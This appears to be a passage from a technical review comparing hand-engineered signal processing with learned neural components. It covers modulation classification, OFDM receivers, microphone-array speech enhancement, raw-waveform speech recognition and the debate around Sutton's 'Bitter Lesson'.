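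The cumulants' weakness at low SNR follows from the formula. Yin and colleagues scale every recording to the same energy, so noise shrinks $C_{40}$ by a factor of $(\gamma/(1+\gamma))^2$, where $\gamma$ is the SNR as a ratio. For QPSK, $C_{40}$ goes from −1 without noise to −0.25 at 0 dB and −0.008 at −10 dB. With 128 independent samples of almost pure noise, the estimate of $C_{40}$ has a standard deviation of about 0.3, far larger than the value itself. The network can also use the order of the samples, which $C_{40}$ ignores, and this probably explains its lead on weak signals.

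Both parts still confuse schemes with 16 and 64 grid points at 18 dB, and combining the parts did not solve this. The two schemes have $C_{40}$ values of −0.68 and −0.62, and even without noise, an estimate from 128 independent samples of the 16-point scheme scatters by about 0.09.

How the two parts were combined made little difference. Averaging their probabilities gave 55.6%. Switching between them at a fixed SNR gave 55.1%, even when the program was given the true SNR, because switching discards whatever the weaker part could contribute.

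Yin and colleagues tuned the cumulant classifiers with a random search but trained the network with fixed settings, so FuseAMC's gain over the classifiers is more convincing than its gain over the network. They trained on about 22,000 recordings, a tenth of the dataset. In *GLCR*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report 65.15% accuracy for a single network of 360,000 weights on signals from the same dataset. The two papers used different training and test samples, but the gap suggests that a better network could remove much of FuseAMC's advantage.

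The combination also struggled with unfamiliar data. Adding a simulated echo to the test signals cut the network's accuracy to 40.9% and the trees' to 46.9%. FuseAMC scored 47.0%, while the plain average scored 50.5%. The logistic regression had learned its weights on clean data, so it gave the network too much influence on the altered signals. With a small error in the carrier frequency, FuseAMC scored 35.1% and the network alone 36.4%.

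### Adding hand-made statistics inside or after the network

Lu and colleagues use hand-made statistics for a different task, choosing which of seven specialised networks should process an unknown signal. Some of these networks classify modulation or radar pulses, and others remove noise or separate mixed signals.

A small convolutional network routed 94.91% of test signals correctly. Most of its errors were mix-ups between signals meant for a modulation classifier and signals meant for a denoiser. In validation data between 0 and 10 dB, it sent 371 of 372 signals meant for the classifier to the denoiser.

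Lu and colleagues therefore added a second stage that runs only when these two groups are the network's top candidates, which happened for 18% of signals. In this stage, boosted trees decide using four statistics, including the flatness of the spectrum and the kurtosis of the amplitude, which measures how often extreme values occur. Accuracy rose to 96.16%.

They also tried adding the same statistics inside the network, as corrections to its scores for the two groups. This version reached only 94.83%, 1.33 points below the two-stage system and 0.08 points below the network without any statistics. Since repeated training runs of the full system varied by 0.13 points, the statistics gave no benefit here but probably did no harm. Between 0 and 10 dB, this version still recognised almost none of the modulation signals.

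A likely reason is that a correction has to outweigh the network's mistake. If the wrong group leads by 5 points, a correction of 2 points leaves the answer unchanged. The second stage avoids this because it doesn't use the network's scores. The classifier also matters. With logistic regression in place of the trees, the second stage lowered accuracy to 94.15%, so a simple weighted sum of the four statistics does not separate the groups. A correction based on such a sum would have had the same problem. Lu and colleagues tested only one design, so other ways of fusing the statistics inside a network might work.

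The statistics contained information that the network had not captured, since accuracy stayed at 94.91% when the trees received the network's internal features instead. But the statistics could not replace the network, because they were correct for only 85.65% of signals when used alone for all seven groups.

That extra information may be artificial. Lu and colleagues made the denoising signals by adding noise to the cleanest recordings in the modulation dataset, so both groups contain the same kinds of transmission. Yet the four statistics separated the two groups perfectly at 6 dB. The statistics may reflect how each dataset was produced, which would not help a receiver in the field.

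### A receiver that chooses between two decoders

A phone or base station has to undo the radio channel's effects before it can read the data. The transmitter sends pilots, which are symbols the receiver already knows, and a classical receiver uses them to estimate the channel by least squares. It then corrects the data with a linear MMSE filter. A trained network can perform both steps and often makes fewer errors, but it may fail on channels unlike those in its training data.

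*Hybrid Neural/Traditional OFDM Receiver with Learnable Decider* (Obeed and Jian, 2025) keeps both a neural and a traditional receiver and adds a network that chooses between them for each block of data, using only the pilots as input. The network's training label is 1 if the neural receiver made fewer bit errors on that block and 0 otherwise. Only the selected receiver runs. The choosing network has about 300,000 weights, and the neural receiver has 1.2 million.

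Choosing the better receiver for each block can produce fewer errors than using either one throughout. For example, if the neural receiver makes 2 errors on one block and 30 on the next, while the classical one makes 10 and 12, the neural receiver totals 32 errors, the classical one totals 22, and choosing the better one for each block gives 14.

Obeed and Jian simulated 18 kinds of channel. They trained the neural receiver on three of them in one set of tests and on seven in another. They also gave the chooser examples from one further channel on which the neural receiver was likely to fail. On one unfamiliar channel, the neural receiver did worse than the classical one, and the chooser correctly picked the classical one. On another, the chooser picked the neural receiver at low SNR and the classical one at high SNR. When the channel was drawn at random from all 18, the hybrid matched or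 beat the better of the two receivers.

The chooser therefore learned from examples of failure, which FuseAMC's logistic regression did not have. The hybrid protected against failure more than it improved accuracy, because it can at best match the neural receiver on a channel where that receiver always does better.

The classical baseline was fairly weak because least squares uses no knowledge of the channel's statistics. A classical receiver with an MMSE channel estimate would probably win on more blocks. Obeed and Jian report error rates only as curves, so the average gain is hard to judge.

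### Enhancing speech with several microphones

Beamforming favours sound from one direction by adding the signals from a row of microphones with suitable weights. The standard version chooses the weights that leave the wanted voice unchanged and let through as little noise as possible. Computing them requires the covariances of the speech and of the noise across the microphones, which are not known in advance.

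*Microphone Array Signal Processing and Deep Learning for Speech Enhancement* (Haeb-Umbach, Nakatani and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to fill this gap. In a common hybrid, a network marks which parts of the spectrogram contain mostly speech and which contain mostly noise. The software averages over each set to get the speech and noise covariances, and the classical formula then gives the weights.

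Haeb-Umbach and colleagues find that combining neural networks with classical signal processing is often effective. Their best example is guided source separation, in which a network detects who is speaking when, and a classical statistical model is then fitted to the recording and assigns each frequency to a speaker. Most entries in two recent competitions on transcribing dinner parties, including the top ones, used this method. The classical model adapts to a new room with a few seconds of sound, so it needs no training data from that room.

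Haeb-Umbach and colleagues also report a clear drift towards purely learned systems. Researchers first replaced the covariance estimates with networks, then the formula for the weights, then the Fourier transform, and finally the beamformer itself. They suggest that this is partly because new tools attract researchers, and partly because the field is now mature enough for small errors in a classical model to matter.

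Beamforming is limited by its assumption that one weighted sum of the microphone signals is enough. This is true if the noise is Gaussian, because the beamformer's output then contains all the information in the microphone signals about the voice, and a network that processes the output afterwards loses nothing. This result does not apply when the noise is other people talking, because speech is not Gaussian.

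Suppose the wanted voice $s$ reaches two microphones equally. One interfering talker adds $(a, -a)$ to the two recordings and another adds $(b, 0)$. They take turns, each talking half the time at the same power. To keep $s$ unchanged when summing the recordings, their weights must add to 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 cancel the first talker but leave half of $b$, while weights of 0 and 1 cancel the second but leave all of $a$. The best fixed pair, 0.4 and 0.6, leaves 10% of the interfering power.

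A system that could tell which talker was speaking could switch its weights to remove both talkers. It would need knowledge of speech to tell them apart, because either talker can often produce the same pair of readings. The hybrid's fixed weights merge the two recordings into one before any later network can use that knowledge. Hybrids whose weights adapt to changes in the scene avoid part of this loss. But when the noise is a mixture of Gaussians, the MMSE estimator combines direction and frequency nonlinearly, and no beamformer followed by a separate filter can reproduce it.

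The evidence that learned systems do better is patchy, because researchers have tested them on different recordings. These systems also depend on simulated training data, in which people usually stay still.

### The argument for learning everything

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known general case against building human knowledge into AI systems. Sutton argues that such knowledge helps while data and computing power are scarce, but that as computation gets cheaper it holds systems back, and general methods that can use more computation overtake them. His examples are chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition. In the 1970s, statistical methods for speech recognition beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

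In signal processing, the argument is strongest where a classical step is slightly wrong. The fixed weights in the two-talker example leave 10% of the interference no matter how much data the designer has, while a learned step has no such limit. A hybrid that outperforms a fully learned system today could therefore fall behind it once training data become plentiful.

Speech recognition partly fits this pattern. *Deep Learning for Audio Signal Processing* (Purwins, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how its input became less processed over time. For decades, engineers computed a spectrum in mel bands, took its logarithm and applied a further transform to compress it. Deep networks worked better without that transform, which left the log-mel spectrogram as the input, and some researchers went on to use the raw waveform.

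Zhu, Engel and Hannun (2016) showed in *Learning Multiscale Features Directly From Waveforms* that a recogniser using raw waveforms could beat one using spectrograms. They trained networks of 35 million weights on 2,400 hours of speech and changed only the first stage.

| First stage | Step along the recording | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 10 ms | 28.1% |
| 161 learned filters | 10 ms | 32.3% |
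| 161 learned filters | 2 ms | 26.9% |
| 161 learned filters | 0.5 ms | 26.1% |
| 1,120 learned filters of three lengths | 0.25, 1 and 10 ms | 23.3% |

The best version cut the error rate by 17% relative to the spectrogram. (Zhu and colleagues give 20.7%, which is the difference as a share of the lower rate.)

The step size matters because a single filter's output depends on where in a cycle it lands. A 500 Hz tone repeats every 2 ms, so a filter that moves in 10 ms steps lands at the same point in the cycle and may output zero each time. With 0.5 ms steps, it lands on four points per cycle, and the largest of the four outputs is at least 71% of the peak. A spectrogram avoids the problem by using a sine and a cosine for each frequency.

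The learned filters needed more computation and memory than the spectrogram, and they did worse when the next layers used two-dimensional convolutions, as many leading recognisers did then. Those layers rely on neighbouring channels holding neighbouring frequencies, but learned filters come in no particular order.

More recent evidence shows that the result depends on data. In *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models*, Loweimi, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared three learned first layers with a hand-designed mel filterbank on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences, measuring error rates in recognising individual speech sounds. They also pretrained the same networks on a larger set of newspaper readings.

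| First stage | Trained on TIMIT only | Pretrained on more speech |
|---|---|---|
| Mel filterbank | 14.1% | 13.1% |
| Triangular filters with learned positions and widths | 15.3% | 12.6% |
| Unconstrained learned filters | 15.8% | 12.3% |

With more data, the order reversed completely, from the most constrained system doing best to the least constrained doing best. The two learned versions differ by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, too little to rely on, but the change relative to the filterbank is larger and matches Sutton's account.

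Hand-designed input is still common in large speech models. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper takes an 80-band log-mel spectrogram with one spectrum every 10 ms. This reduces each second of sound from 16,000 time steps to 100, which saves the network a great deal of computation. *MelT* (2026) reports a test that replaced Whisper's spectrogram with a slightly different hand-designed one and left the network's weights unchanged. The word error rate stayed practically the same for the medium-sized and larger models, but rose by 1.7 to 2.5 points for the two smallest. Large networks seem to tolerate changes in the details of the spectrogram, much as the classifiers behind learnable filterbanks did. However, the test compared only spectrograms, so it does not show whether raw audio would be better.

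### Replies to the argument

Brooks answered Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that engineers designed convolution into image networks because objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and argued that learning this from scratch would take many times more computation. Sutton concedes part of this in his essay, which says that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. The disagreement is therefore about how much structure to build in. Brooks adds that people also put knowledge into a system by choosing its architecture and by collecting and labeling its training data.

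Limited data is a practical objection to learning every step, because researchers can't always record more examples and a known step leaves fewer weights to learn, as in the error bound for known operators. A shortage of data does not always call for a classical step, but the classical input did better in one test with limited data. In *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025) trained recognisers on 311 hours of telephone calls. The word error rate was 11.5% with log-mel input and 12.4% with learned filters, which overfitted.

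Vieting and colleagues traced part of the problem to a standard training technique that hides random blocks of time and frequency. With learned filters, neighbouring channels can respond to unrelated frequencies, so hiding a block of channels does not hide a frequency range. They instead hid blocks in a Fourier transform of the recording, then transformed it back before the learned filters, a step needed only in training. They also varied the speed of the speech. The learned system then reached 11.3%, against 11.2% or 11.3% for log-mel with similar treatment.

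Relying on computation is also harder on small devices. Brooks notes that the computers in self-driving cars use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. A combined system can need little computation. FuseAMC trains in under three minutes on one processor core, and the trees add less than 2% to the network's arithmetic. Classical steps can also reduce the network's work, as heterodyning did for Aframe. However, Obeed and Jian's receiver chooses between two complete receivers, so a device must store both.

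Rare failures are harder to fix with more data. Brooks gives the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, although the signs have different colours. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues similarly argue that, in speech, a classical component may score lower on familiar data yet keep the output physically reasonable on unfamiliar recordings. They recommend choosing components by their reliability over a wide range of data instead of their score on one dataset.

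These comparisons are consistent with Sutton's claim about the long run, since he accepts that built-in knowledge helps for a time. It would help an engineer with a fixed amount of data and computing power to know when the learned system overtakes the others, but Sutton's essay gives no way to predict that.

### Unequal comparisons

In many published comparisons, the systems differ in more than whether their parts are engineered or learned. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, asks researchers to give baselines a fair tuning budget and to separate the effect of a new idea from that of extra weights, pretraining or computation. He also distinguishes between showing that a method scores higher, showing that the proposed idea caused the gain, and showing that the gain holds on other data.

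Combining any two classifiers that make different mistakes tends to raise accuracy, even if both are networks of the same kind. Yin and colleagues did not test an average of two convolutional networks, so it is unclear how much of FuseAMC's gain required cumulants. Adding a second convolutional network probably would not produce the 7-point improvement at high SNR, but it might produce the smaller overall gain.

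Vieting and colleagues' learned filters have only about 21,000 weights, but they produce 750 features per time step, compared with 80 for log-mel. The layer that receives these features therefore grows from 1.3 million to 12.3 million weights. Some of the overfitting may come from that layer, and testing a version with fewer output features could help show whether it does.

Weak classical baselines make learning look better, the opposite effect to untuned networks. Examples are Obeed and Jian's least-squares channel estimate and the LabVIEW frequency estimator in the ring-laser study.

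Unequal data and pretraining are a particular problem in studies of raw audio. According to *HELIX* (2026), earlier studies established that networks can work from the waveform, but could not separate the effect of the input from the effects of scale, pretraining and network architecture. *HELIX* holds model size fixed while changing the input and the type of network, and repeats the comparison on tasks with recordings of different lengths.
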